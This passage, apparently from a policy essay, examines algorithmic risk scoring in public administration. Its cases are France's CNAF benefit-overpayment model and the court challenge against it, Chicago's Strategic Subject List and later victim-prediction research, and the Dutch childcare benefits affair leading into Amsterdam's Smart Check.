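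The fund has good reasons to care about overpayments. The Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), a public ombudsman and one of the model's main critics, accepts that the offices must check claims. Its *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) cites an official estimate that put fraud in CNAF's branch at €3.87 billion. It also cites a government survey in which three quarters of French people thought many recipients were not entitled to their benefits, a view that a system funded by compulsory contributions can't ignore for long.

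### How the fund built the score

CNAF introduced data mining in 2011 as part of its policy against fraud. It later widened the purpose to include honest mistakes and arrears owed to families, but this did not change what the model predicts. CNAF said in a 2022 press release that it looked for situations likely to cause an overpayment, and that a check could also turn up arrears. A 2024 legal complaint, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, quotes the release.

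Two versions matter for the current dispute.

| | 2018 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| In use | From late 2019 | From January 2026 |
| Period of the training data | October 2015 to March 2017 | October 2021 to March 2023 |
| Source of the labels | Random checks | Random checks of 12,000 households |
| Target variable | Overpayment of at least €600 over at least 6 months | The same |
| Source code | Withheld while in use | Public since January 15, 2026 |

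The labels are the best part of the design. They come from about 6,000 households that the offices draw at random and check each year, whatever their score, so they don't depend on whom the offices already suspected. The national audit court examines how representative the sample is. The fund also freezes the model for several years so that the results of targeted checks don't feed back into it. In the random sample, 18% of households had an overpayment that was large enough and lasted long enough to count.

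The new model is a logistic regression with a published odds ratio for each characteristic. The odds of a large overpayment are the probability that a household has one divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the ratios multiply. For example, two households might differ only in their benefits. The first receives no *prime d'activité* and less than €200 a month in total, while the second receives more than €250 in *prime d'activité* and about €600 in total. The second household's odds are 2.7 × 1.5, or about 4, times as high. If the first had a 10% risk of a large overpayment, the second's risk would be about 31%.

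CNAF attributes most of these ratios to the benefit rules. Families must declare their income for the *prime d'activité* every quarter, and many misunderstand what to include. A larger benefit also makes any mistake more likely to exceed €600. The designers left out gender, nationality and address, along with records of earlier checks and how often people phone the office or log in. They were willing to use disability benefits as a variable, but these dropped out for statistical reasons.

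The current score combines two regressions because France changed the benefit declarations while CNAF was rebuilding the model. Since March 2025, the quarterly declarations for RSA and the *prime d'activité* have been prefilled with income data from employers and other benefit bodies, which should prevent many errors. One regression, with 17 variables, covers the months before prefilling, and the other, with 11, covers the months after. The score is an average of the two, weighted by the number of months in each period over the previous two years, so from March 2027 only the second will count.

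Households can correct their prefilled income if it is wrong. In the second regression, CNAF multiplies a household's risk by 2.9 if its corrections lower the figure by more than €150 a month on average in at least two declarations and a specialist unit has not reviewed them. CNAF told its ethics committee that such corrections are rare and mostly mistaken, so the variable may well predict overpayments. But it also acknowledged that the prefilled data are sometimes late or wrong, and a family that corrects a real mistake this way gets a higher score. The training data end more than a year before anyone saw a prefilled form, so CNAF seems to have estimated the effect from people who had declared less than their payroll records showed. Those people may differ from people who deliberately correct a prefilled figure.

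### From a score to a check

The score leads to under 1% of the fund's checks but about half of its in-person checks. Of 31.5 million checks in 2024, 92% were automatic corrections after an exchange of data with another agency. Staff carried out 2.5 million checks on documents and 91,000 in person. The score led to 166,000 checks, about a third of them in person by CNAF's account. In-person checks are done by sworn inspectors, who have wider powers than other staff.

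The Défenseur des droits visited three local offices to see how they use the scores. Under national instructions, households with the highest scores get in-person checks and the rest get document checks. For in-person checks, a manager draws up a list and picks cases from it by their own criteria, without reporting the choice to CNAF. For document checks, staff must work through the whole list, with exceptions such as households they have already checked. Inspectors are not supposed to see the score or know what the model looks for, but complaints to the ombudsman show that their reports sometimes state why a household was selected.

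CNAF sets each office an annual target for the financial effect of its checks, and managers request enough cases to reach it. This pressure to find large errors is separate from the model and would exist even if offices picked households by hand.

Whether this amounts to a threat frame is debatable. CNAF says it is looking for errors rather than fraud, and only 7% of the checks that the score prompts end with a finding of fraud. Amnesty International's *France* (2024) argues that the system treats marginalized people with suspicion from the outset. The score's target does not support the strongest version of that charge, because it counts honest mistakes and deliberate lies in the same way. The suspicion comes more from the response to a high score, which is an inspection when it could also be an offer of help with the form.

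### Why the model looks for only one kind of error

Members of CNAF's ethics committee, which includes academics, anti-poverty groups and staff, asked why the model was trained to find only overpayments when underpayments also occur. CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the minutes of the meeting on October 6, 2025, gives the fund's answer that, over time, recipients or the offices correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. The fund's later presentation reports that 10% of underpayments and 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, and adds that overpayments are the more common error.

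This argument is serious because a check is worth most where nobody would otherwise fix the mistake. The fund does not say whether its percentages apply to sums of money, but suppose they do. If there were €100 each of overpayments and underpayments at the start, €60 of the overpayments and €10 of the underpayments would remain after two years, a ratio of six to one. If overpayments were three times as large at the start, as they were among all corrections in 2024, the ratio would be eighteen to one. An office that could keep only one list and wanted to correct as much money as possible should choose the list of overpayments.

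The explanation for the difference is also plausible. A family that receives too little has a reason to complain, while one that receives too much may not notice or may keep quiet. Earlier detection can even help an overpaid family by leaving it less to repay. An overpayment of €150 a month adds up to €300 after two months and €2,100 after fourteen.

But the argument only supports giving overpayments priority, and CNAF uses it to justify ignoring underpayments altogether. Many overpayments also correct themselves, so the designers counted only those that lasted at least six months. They could define a second target in the same way, as an underpayment of at least €600 that has lasted six months or more. The 90% figure is a reason to leave out short underpayments, and a second model would try to find the families in the remaining 10%.

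A shortage of data doesn't explain the choice either. The random checks record both overpayments and underpayments, and CNAF used them to calculate its 90% and 40% figures. There may be too few long underpayments among 12,000 households to train a good model, but the fund has not offered this as its reason. A trial would need few staff, since 10,000 document checks on households that might be owed money would equal 0.4% of the document checks staff carried out in 2024.

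Budgets better explain the focus on overpayments. The presentation justifies targeting partly by limited staff, and an office with a financial target has little reason to look for underpayments if they don't count toward it. But prefilled forms are now making many checks unnecessary, and CNAF plans to use the freed staff time for more data-mining checks and for serious fraud. The offices will then go further down the list of likely overpayments, while CNAF has announced no equivalent list for underpayments.

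The 90% figure also does not reflect the harm caused by delays. If an office underpays a mother by €150 a month and sends her the €2,100 fourteen months later, her case counts as corrected, even if she has fallen behind on the rent in the meantime. The fund has not published who makes up the other 10%. They could be people with small discrepancies who never bothered to write in, or people who struggle with the forms and don't know they are owed anything. The case for a second target is much stronger if they are the latter.

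CNAF also replies that every check covers the whole file and can end in the family's favor. This is true, and the fund points out that a quarter of the corrected money went to families. But that share covers all 31.5 million checks, most of them automatic, so it is weak evidence about checks that begin with a high score. An underpaid household with a low risk of overpayment will rarely reach the top of the list. The fund has promised to monitor how much money owed to families turns up in data-mining checks, which would show how much the current model finds by accident. It tested the new model against the old one on two measures, the share of checked households with a target overpayment and the average amount overpaid.

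The most direct test would be to retrain the model on a different target and see whom it selects. A working group of the ethics committee discussed a modest version of this, raising the threshold from €600 to €1,000. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) records that this would require disproportionate work, because the whole model would have to be rebuilt, including the selection of variables. The fund had compared other thresholds using descriptive statistics and found none that was clearly better, so it kept €600. Benefits have risen with inflation since 2018, so the same threshold now catches smaller errors in real terms. The workload is hard to judge from outside, but CNAF had just built two regressions with the same method, and a third on existing data seems worth the effort to learn how the choice of target affects 13.8 million households.

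### People who never claimed

The 90% leaves out some families because the random checks sample only people who already receive a benefit from an office. A worker who is entitled to the *prime d'activité* but has never applied for any benefit has no file, so nobody can record an underpayment. A family that receives housing aid but has not claimed RSA may also be missed, even though it has a file, because CNAF describes an underpayment as the result of a mistaken declaration and this family has made no declaration for RSA. The Défenseur des droits cites an estimate that 34% of people entitled to RSA do not receive it.

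CNAF does use its data to look for some of these people. According to a footnote in its presentation, the family branch also runs targeted campaigns to improve access to benefits, particularly the *prime d'activité*. The footnote gives no method, number of households or results, while the presentation lists the overpayment model's variables and odds ratios over several pages. Members of the ethics committee called unclaimed benefits the essential counterpoint to detecting overpayments and asked to discuss them. CNAF replied that it had already planned to discuss the subject during part of the next meeting, on December 1, 2025.

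The two uses of the data differ in the consequences of a mistake. A campaign targets households that are probably entitled to a benefit they do not receive, and a household contacted by mistake loses little more than the time spent on an application. With the overpayment score, a wrongful flag can lead to a demand for two years of documents or a home visit, while a missed case costs public money and lets a debt grow. CNAF could therefore run a campaign on much weaker evidence than an inspection requires, without a very accurate model. It could reasonably start with households that have low wages on record and already receive a housing benefit but not the *prime d'activité*.

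The campaigns also affect the risk scores. A worker who responds to one and begins to receive the *prime d'activité* will get a higher overpayment score, because receiving it multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 1.2 to 2.7, depending on the amount and the regression. The increase is reasonable, since people do make more mistakes with this benefit, but it means the fund invites people to claim a benefit and then becomes more likely to inspect them because they claimed it.

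According to the Défenseur des droits, fear of checks and fraud accusations may deter people from claiming. This is plausible for people with little money who can't risk a repayment demand. The rate of unclaimed RSA doesn't prove it, though, because people also fail to claim benefits they have never heard of or find too complicated.

### Single parents and the highest scores

The model concentrates checks on single parents out of proportion to their share of the overpayments it targets. Under the 2018 model, they made up 43% of the households with the top 5% of scores and 49% of those in the top 1%, but they account for only 27% of the long and large overpayments. They have more overpayments than other recipients, with 31% of their files containing a long one, against 18% overall. Together, these figures imply that single parents are about 16% of recipients.

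A ranking can produce this result even if every probability is correct. It puts the riskiest households first, so a group with a moderately higher risk can fill much of the top of the list. The overpaid households in lower-risk groups, which together are the majority, mostly go unchecked. Some members of the ethics committee wanted CNAF to study the people who escape checks as well as those who face too many. The working group noted that the share of single parents among checked households would fall from about 50% if the offices checked 1% of households to 40 to 43% if they checked 5%. Under the new regression for the period after prefilling, single parents make up 40% of the top 5%.

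CNAF responds that the model follows the rules of the benefits rather than types of people. It points out that families with no income at all have relatively low scores, because they have little to declare wrongly, and that random selection would check them more often. It also suggests that inspectors without the model might choose cases by their own, possibly biased, criteria. These are good arguments against going back to the inspectors' judgment, but they don't show that inspection is the best response to a risk that comes largely from complicated forms.

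The model's results suggest that helping households with their declarations could prevent many errors. Where a professional guardian manages a household's file, only 6% of files have a large overpayment, and the odds of one are 0.3 times those of a similar household without a guardian. CNAF attributes this to the guardian's help with declarations. The comparison is not an experiment, though, and people with guardians may differ in ways the model does not measure. A member of the ethics committee proposed comparing a prevention campaign with targeted checks. The fund agreed that support matters, and said it was studying the causes of overpayments and would use the model to plan prevention.

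### The case before the Conseil d'État

On October 15, 2024, fifteen organizations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. They included the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International's French section and ANAS, an association of social workers. Formally, they are challenging CNAF's refusal to repeal its decision to use the algorithm. Ten more groups had joined them by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026).

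One of their arguments relies on European data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision. CNAF replies that a staff member always decides whether to open a check.

The fund's own minutes contain mixed evidence on whether staff simply followed the score. Under the 2018 model, 37% of households with a score of 0.9 or more went unchecked for a year, which suggests that they did not. The same minutes state that the offices checked nearly all the households in the top 1%. Both can be true if more than 1% of households scored 0.9 or more. Managers seem to have real discretion over visits, where they plan routes and select cases, but staff seem to have much less over document checks, where they must work through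 the list.

The plaintiffs also argue that the model discriminates. Their main evidence for indirect discrimination is a study by CNAF's statistics department that compares the 5% of households with the highest scores to all recipients in 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief published in February 2026, reports that people on RSA, the *prime d'activité*, housing aid and support for disabled children are among those over-represented in the top 5%, under both the old and new models. CNAF told the court that its study was not reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. The plaintiffs answer that the checks in 2021 reached about 1.9% of households, so almost all of them would have fallen within the top 5%.

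On this point the plaintiffs have the better case about the old model, since CNAF's working group also recorded that the great majority of checked households were in the top 5%. The group was more cautious about the new model, because prefilled forms are changing both the errors and the checks. CNAF also wrote that its targeting tends "par construction" (by design) to affect poorer households more than richer ones. The plaintiffs go too far in treating this as an admission, because it describes an effect of looking for errors in means-tested benefits, not an intent to target the poor.

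The direct discrimination claim concerns the variables themselves. CNAF argues that it needs information such as income and family composition to calculate benefits. The plaintiffs reply that using a person's income to select them for inspection harms them, whereas using it to calculate their benefit does not. The distinction is sound, and CNAF partly concedes the point in its presentation, where it acknowledges that some variables reflect economic situation, which French discrimination law protects. A later brief on ANAS's website argues that targeting single parents, most of whom are women, is also direct discrimination by sex.

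Much therefore depends on whether the fund can justify the difference in treatment as necessary and appropriate. Random checks would find a large overpayment in 18% of cases, so the model has to do much better to be worth its side effects. CNAF told its ethics committee that the new model outperformed the old one in tests between April and July 2025, but the minutes give no figures. CNAF also plans to compare the results of real checks with those of random selection and of a simple list of the households that receive the most money, and these comparisons would be more useful to the court than further argument about intentions.

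The Défenseur des droits sent the court an opinion in October 2025 that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirmed the discrimination. In an April 2026 report on several benefit bodies, the Défenseur concluded that they had justified their targeting only loosely and evaluated its effects poorly. It recommended that they tell people in each individual decision when an algorithm helped select their file. CNAF had been late in doing this, but it has become more open. According to the report, it has now published the variables of both the 2018 and the 2025 models. La Quadrature du Net was still asking for the older one in late January.

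CNAF replaced the model during the case, so the plaintiffs have asked the judges to consider the new version if they reject the challenge to the old one. They also want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but there was no public report of a judgment by early December.

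## Chicago: a list of likely shooting victims used as a list of suspects

CNAF's target variable plainly shows that the fund is looking for overpayments. The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List had a more sympathetic target. Its first version, from 2013, estimated who was most likely to become a homicide victim, and the department sent the names to local commanders so that they could intervene before those people were killed. Officers also used the list to look for suspects in shootings.

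The department had good reason to want such a list. Chicago averaged 38 homicides a month between 2004 and 2014, and the sociologist Andrew Papachristos and his colleagues had found that gun violence is concentrated in small social networks. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for the research organization RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. They describe its aim as directing limited resources to people at risk of taking part in gun violence, "either as victims or perpetrators". From the start, this aim was broader than the list's prediction target, which was likely victims only.

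### How the model picked 426 people

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model from police records, using two numbers for each person. The first was the number of people arrested with him who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of victims who had been arrested with someone else arrested with him. The model used links from the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. It fitted a quadratic curve, so each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

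Neither number measures whether a person has hurt anyone. If a man and his friend were arrested together for trespassing and the friend was later killed, the man has a first-degree link, even if he has never carried a gun.

For people with many links, the curve put the odds of being killed at thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues suspect this was mostly an artefact of the curve, and the designers capped the score at "500+". Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers plus everyone at the cap. Headquarters then reviewed the names using its own intelligence and left some high scorers off. The list sent out on March 26, 2013, named 426 people, nearly all men and about three quarters of them African-American.

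### What commanders heard, and what officers did

The RAND team interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at COMPSTAT, the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their areas. The department called the people on the list "persons of interest" and told commanders to choose suitable interventions themselves. It mainly advised them to use the programs in its gang violence strategy where possible. These programs allowed tougher legal sanctions, though officers reported using them on very few listed people.

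The list never came up in more than two thirds of the presentations. Senior officers discussed it and gave advice in fewer than one in five. They suggested letting beat officers contact the people on the list, using fugitive teams to find them, and looking for ways to detain them for long periods instead of arresting them for minor offences. Long detention might keep someone from being shot, but an officer whose aim was to protect him would be unlikely to choose it first.

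In seven districts, officers went looking for people on the list, usually at home. In ten, they were to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, especially if he was acting suspiciously. The other five mixed the two approaches. Only one district had a formal preventive program, in which the commander or her deputy and a non-profit that coordinates services for ex-offenders visited people and told them or their families that they were at heightened risk of being killed. The program covered fewer than 5% of the people on the list, and RAND could not find out whether any of them received a service.

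Neglect explains much of this, since commanders received names without a plan. Saunders and colleagues question whether the pilot counts as a prevention strategy. Officers told to do something about a person, with no job or counselling to offer, will tend to stop him or knock on his door. But neglect doesn't explain the advice about long detention, or why the department called potential murder victims "persons of interest".

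### What the evaluation found

Saunders and colleagues first tested whether the list had reduced homicides across the city. Their time-series model showed about 3.9 fewer homicides a month from April 2013. They then repeated the test with false starting dates and found similar drops for every month back to October 2012, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

The researchers also studied what happened to the people on the list. The department would not assign people to the list at random, but headquarters had left off some high scorers, who could serve as a comparison. The researchers took 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim and weighted them to resemble the listed group in age, race, arrests and earlier police contact. After weighting, the listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores and more second-degree links, so the final regressions adjusted for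 both.

| Outcome over the following year | Listed people relative to comparison group (1 = no difference) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |

Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's risk of being shot or killed. The only clear difference was in arrests for shootings: nine people on the list were arrested, compared with five in the matched group. The researchers also tested a combined outcome and found no clear difference. With five tests and so few arrests, some of the difference in arrests may be due to chance.

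The list also left out nearly everyone it was meant to protect. It included only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year. Another 64 victims were linked to an earlier victim but not listed. To cover all 67, the police would have had to list about 18,000 people, and they would still have missed five out of six victims. People on the list were much more likely to be killed than Chicagoans without a criminal record (0.7% died by homicide within the year, compared with 0.003%), but 423 of the 426 were not killed.

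People on the list were arrested for shootings more often than the comparison group. They were also about 50% more likely to have a contact card, which officers fill in after an encounter, but this extra contact with the police accounted for almost none of the extra arrests. The researchers also found no sign that the list had provoked more shootings. The police said the extra arrests came from looking at people on the list as possible suspects when a shooting happened.

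The matching doesn't show whether this caused the arrests. Headquarters had used its own intelligence to choose who went on the list, and may have favored men whom officers already suspected of violence. Those men would be arrested more often even without a list, and adjusting for age or arrest history would not remove the difference. The department's own account is therefore better evidence than the 2.88 figure that officers used the list to find suspects.

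Police had some reason to look for suspects on the list. About 2.1% of listed people were arrested for a shooting within the year, compared with 0.5% of the unlisted people who had links, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the list may have helped to identify some perpetrators. But the model estimated a person's chance of being killed, and nobody had tested it as a way to find killers. It also did not separate violent people from people who were in danger because of their friends or, say, a gambling habit, so an officer could not tell from the list which kind of person he was about to visit.

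### Later versions and the end of the program

The police replaced the model several times and changed what it predicted. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the last versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence" (the victim or offender in a shooting) within 18 months. They scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, nearly 400,000 people by July 2018. Because the police give a permanent identification number only to people they arrest, the models could score someone arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim who had never been arrested.

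The scores fed several programs. One, Custom Notification, was supposed to connect people at risk with social services, but a person who received a notification could also face harsher charges if arrested again. Another worked with prosecutors to convict and imprison repeat offenders, and commanders could use the score as one of ten criteria for choosing those offenders. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in arrest reports. Prosecutors sometimes received the scores, and so did the county sheriff, who used them partly for a voluntary anti-violence program in custody.

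Many staff misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members, but in the department's data 16% were confirmed members. Several senior officers believed the models were used only for the notification program, although written directives named other uses.

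The department ended the program on November 1, 2019, shortly after its federal funding ran out. In a later presentation, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, RAND evaluator Hollywood calls the models "largely victim prediction systems" and notes that no proper plan for intervention ever emerged. He also thinks the public misunderstood the models, and lists the list's image as the "bad guy list" among its communication problems. But that image was more than a communication problem, given what the police had told RAND about looking for suspects.

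### A victim model meant for social services

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2024) later used the same department's records for a different purpose. Their model predicts who will be shot within 18 months, so that social programs can reach those people first.

The researchers chose to predict victims rather than shooters mainly because the labels for victims are more reliable. Police in Chicago make an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings, and which cases lead to an arrest depends partly on police decisions. A model trained on arrests would learn to predict those decisions along with people's behavior, and nobody could separate the two. Gunshot wounds are much less likely to go unrecorded, because most victims go to hospital and Illinois requires medical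 staff to report firearm injuries.

The researchers built the model from records on 643,975 people, with 1,411 variables covering their arrests and victimizations and those of people connected to them. They tested it on a later period not used in training. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6%) were shot within 18 months, which is 106 times the rate for the city as a whole. This can't be compared directly with the 0.7% for the 2013 list, which counted only deaths over one year.

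The predictions were about right on average for Black, white and Hispanic people, although Heller and colleagues caution that this does not make every use of them fair. The model could not make predictions for a third of the people who were shot, because they had too little recent contact with police. A program that served only the people at the top of the ranking would reach mostly young Black men and almost no women.

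The 500 include 417 people who were not shot, or about five for every one who was. Whether five is too many depends on what happens to them. If a program offers each of them a job, a person flagged wrongly takes a place that someone else could have used. Heller and colleagues estimate that a program able to halve the risk for this group would pay for itself at up to $190,900 a person. If the police put all 500 under surveillance, the harm of a wrongful flag would fall on the person flagged. The threshold formula could not justify the surveillance, because it would require the probability that a person will shoot someone, and the model estimates the probability that he will be shot.

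### The READI trial

Finding people at risk helps only if someone can offer them something that works. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) tested one program, READI Chicago. It gave men up to 18 months of paid work and group cognitive behavioral therapy, in which they practiced noticing and changing the thoughts that lead to violence. Outreach workers also helped with housing, legal trouble and disputes between participants.

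The men came from five of the city's most violent neighborhoods. An algorithm identified some of them from police records, outreach workers suggested others, and a smaller group was referred from jail or parole. Between August 2017 and March 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men either to be offered a place or to join a control group that could seek help elsewhere. Before the trial, 35% had been shot and 98% had been arrested. The control group had 11 shootings and homicides per 100 men over 20 months, so the men referred were in real danger. Of those offered a place, 55% turned up at least once.

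The researchers had decided in advance to judge READI mainly by an index that gave equal weight to three outcomes: being shot or killed, being arrested for a shooting or homicide, and being arrested for another serious violent crime. The index fell slightly among participants, by 0.049 standard deviations, but chance could easily explain the drop (p = 0.26).

The secondary results are more encouraging but less certain. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, or 2.2 per 100 participants, but the result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for testing three outcomes (p = 0.13). Shootings and homicides suffered by participants fell by 12%, and arrests for other violent crimes rose by 11%, but neither estimate is precise enough to rely on. When Bhatt and colleagues weighted each crime by its cost to society, they estimated savings of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant,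 or 4 to 18 times the cost of the program (p = 0.03). Most of these savings come from the same fall in shootings and homicides, so they don't independently confirm it.

Men referred by outreach workers did much better. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimizations by 43%, with adjusted p-values of 0.03 and 0.08. The improvement was concentrated among men the algorithm also rated as high risk, so outreach referrals and the algorithm seem to have worked better together than either did alone. Heller lists a study of READI's long-term effects as still in progress. So far, the trial shows that a program can find men at very high risk and persuade many of them to take part, but not that READI's services would have saved the people on the 2013 list.

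### What an audit of the model would have missed

An auditor who examined only the first model would have had little reason to suspect a threat frame. The model predicted who would become a homicide victim, and its labels were deaths, which police record far more reliably than offending. The auditor could fairly have criticized the quadratic curve, but a better curve would still have produced a list of people in danger.

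The threat frame entered after the prediction, through the people who received the list, the instructions they got and the lack of services they could offer. How a prediction is used is therefore a separate entry point for the frame, alongside the target variable, labels, action set, threshold, metrics and test scenarios. It differs from the action set because the Chicago model produced only names and scores, and the police chose the actions.

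The later systems make the same point from the other direction, because READI's algorithm had almost the same target as the last police models.

| System | What it predicted | Who received the names or scores | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police list, 2013 | Becoming a homicide victim | District commanders | Visits, stops, gang enforcement, and services in one district |
| Last police versions, to 2019 | Being the victim or offender in a shooting | All sworn officers, and some outside agencies | Offers of services, or tougher prosecution |
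| READI's algorithm | Being a victim or an arrestee in gun violence | Community organizations | An offer of a job and therapy |

READI offered the men work, while the police looked for suspects among people the model behind the 2013 list had identified as likely victims. Yet READI would look more suspicious to someone who compared only what the two models predicted, because its target included arrests and the list's did not.

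Much of this was visible in March 2013. An auditor could have asked why potential victims were "persons of interest", why the guidance pointed to gang programs, and which services each district had available. The answers would have shown that nearly every district had only officers to send. Officers' use of the list after a shooting would have been harder to foresee. To catch that, the department would have needed a rule on permitted uses and a record of who consulted the list and why. Years later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the police were not monitoring how staff used the scores, and that outside agencies had received no guidelines.

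### Turning a victim model back to enforcement

Heller and colleagues' model could also be used to produce a list of suspects. Its data come from the police, and the people it ranks highest are also more likely than others to be arrested for a shooting. A department under pressure to solve shootings would be tempted to use the ranking this way, whatever the model's designers intended.

Heller and colleagues argue against this use. Their results give no basis for treating the risk of being shot as the risk of shooting someone. The researchers also can't measure how well the model identifies offenders, because most shooters are never caught. Stops and surveillance can seriously harm people whom the model ranks wrongly. They cite READI as an example of safer use. The project gave community organizations publicly available information about the men and gave the police none. Participation was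 voluntary, and the organizers consulted neighborhood residents.

These safeguards address what went wrong with the police list, where any officer could look up a score and some scores ended up in arrest reports. They do less to stop a department from making its own list. The police already have the records and would not need the full model, because a simple linear model with ten variables did nearly as well. The 4,244 people ranked highest by the full model included 486 who were shot, and the simple model's top 4,244 included 419. Keeping the names from the police prevents casual misuse, but only a rule that binds the department could stop it from building a similar model.

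Refusing to make such predictions would also have a drawback, because outreach workers can only refer men they know, and their organizations have reason to choose those who are easiest to reach. In READI, the algorithm identified men at high risk whom the outreach workers might never have met.

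## Dutch benefits: the childcare fraud model and Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Netherlands had its own scandal over benefit checks before the French score reached court. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), over six years Dutch officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare allowance fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the national government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By then Amsterdam was designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and city officials wanted to avoid the same mistakes.

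### The childcare benefits affair

The childcare allowance covers part of what working parents pay for daycare or a childminder. The tax authority's benefits office paid it in advance, based on parents' own estimates, and checked the details later. This got money to families quickly but exposed the office to false claims, which it could correct only by recovering money it had already paid.

In April 2013 a television programme showed that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, claim benefits and leave. Members of parliament demanded action, and the government set up a ministerial committee on fraud under Prime Minister Mark Rutte. A law that took effect in 2014 tightened checks and penalties. The benefits office formed a team to investigate childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of organizing fraud.

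The recovery rule that did the most damage predated the alarm about fraud. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, a family with costs of €12,000 and an allowance of €10,000 could owe the full €10,000 if it had receipts for only €1,500 of its own €2,000 share. The Council of State, which hears final appeals in such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

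From 2013 the office also used a model that learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's 2021 study found that they were not told why an application had scored high. One input was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had some reason to look at nationality, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but the authority found that it did not need this input to select applications. Citing the authority's report, Weerts (2026) notes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, that the fraud policy hit parents of non-Dutch origin harder than others.

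Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the affair, which probably overstates the algorithm's part. Many families came under suspicion because they used a particular childcare agency, regardless of their risk score. The model also could not reclaim money. The recovery rule turned suspicion into ruinous debt, and would have done so even if the office had removed nationality from the model.

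### How far securitization explains it

At first sight, the affair fits the Copenhagen School's account well. Politicians presented organized fraudsters as a threat to public money and to support for the welfare state, and harsher measures followed. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry into several decades of Dutch fraud policy also linked harsh laws to political and media pressure.

The roles are harder to assign because in 2013 journalists and members of parliament, the likely audience for a minister's warning, were themselves pressing a government that had seemed too relaxed. The threat also changed. The television report was about people who claimed benefits and left the country, while the parents who later lost their allowance mostly lived in the Netherlands and had children in childcare there.

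The measures were also not exceptional in the theory's sense. Parliament had passed the laws in the usual way, and the courts upheld the recovery rule for years. The inquiry that reported in December 2020 blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. This implies that the office was subject to ordinary scrutiny, which failed. The case therefore fits the Paris School's emphasis on routine better.

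The alarm about fraud cannot have created the recovery rule, which already existed, though it may have made ministers slower to soften it. The advance payment system is a rival explanation for part of the harshness, because an office that pays first and checks later will reclaim money from many people even if it trusts them. But advance payments do not explain why the office reclaimed €10,000 over a missing €500.

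### What Amsterdam wanted to replace

Amsterdam's problem was different because the city checks welfare applications before it pays. Until 2007, it sent staff to every applicant's home. Later, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit without warning. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, told the journalists that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

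Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Internal documents projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) describes the aim as moving the emphasis from checks afterwards to getting the initial award right. This is a good reason to screen applications, because an error that staff find before the first payment leaves nothing to repay, and repayment had ruined families in the childcare affair.

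The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which scores each characteristic separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each one contributed. Meuwese and colleagues point out that the statistics behind each score are still hard to follow, and that an applicant would struggle to challenge them.

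An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the application was worth investigating, a second would investigate, and a third, from the department that pays benefits, would make the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

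### Labels from past suspicion

The city trained the model on labels from about 3,400 past investigations of people whom staff had already thought suspicious, whereas CNAF's labels come from random checks. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whom the city consulted, warned that old biases would carry over. If investigators had more often been mistaken about one ethnic group, the model could learn that this group commits more fraud.

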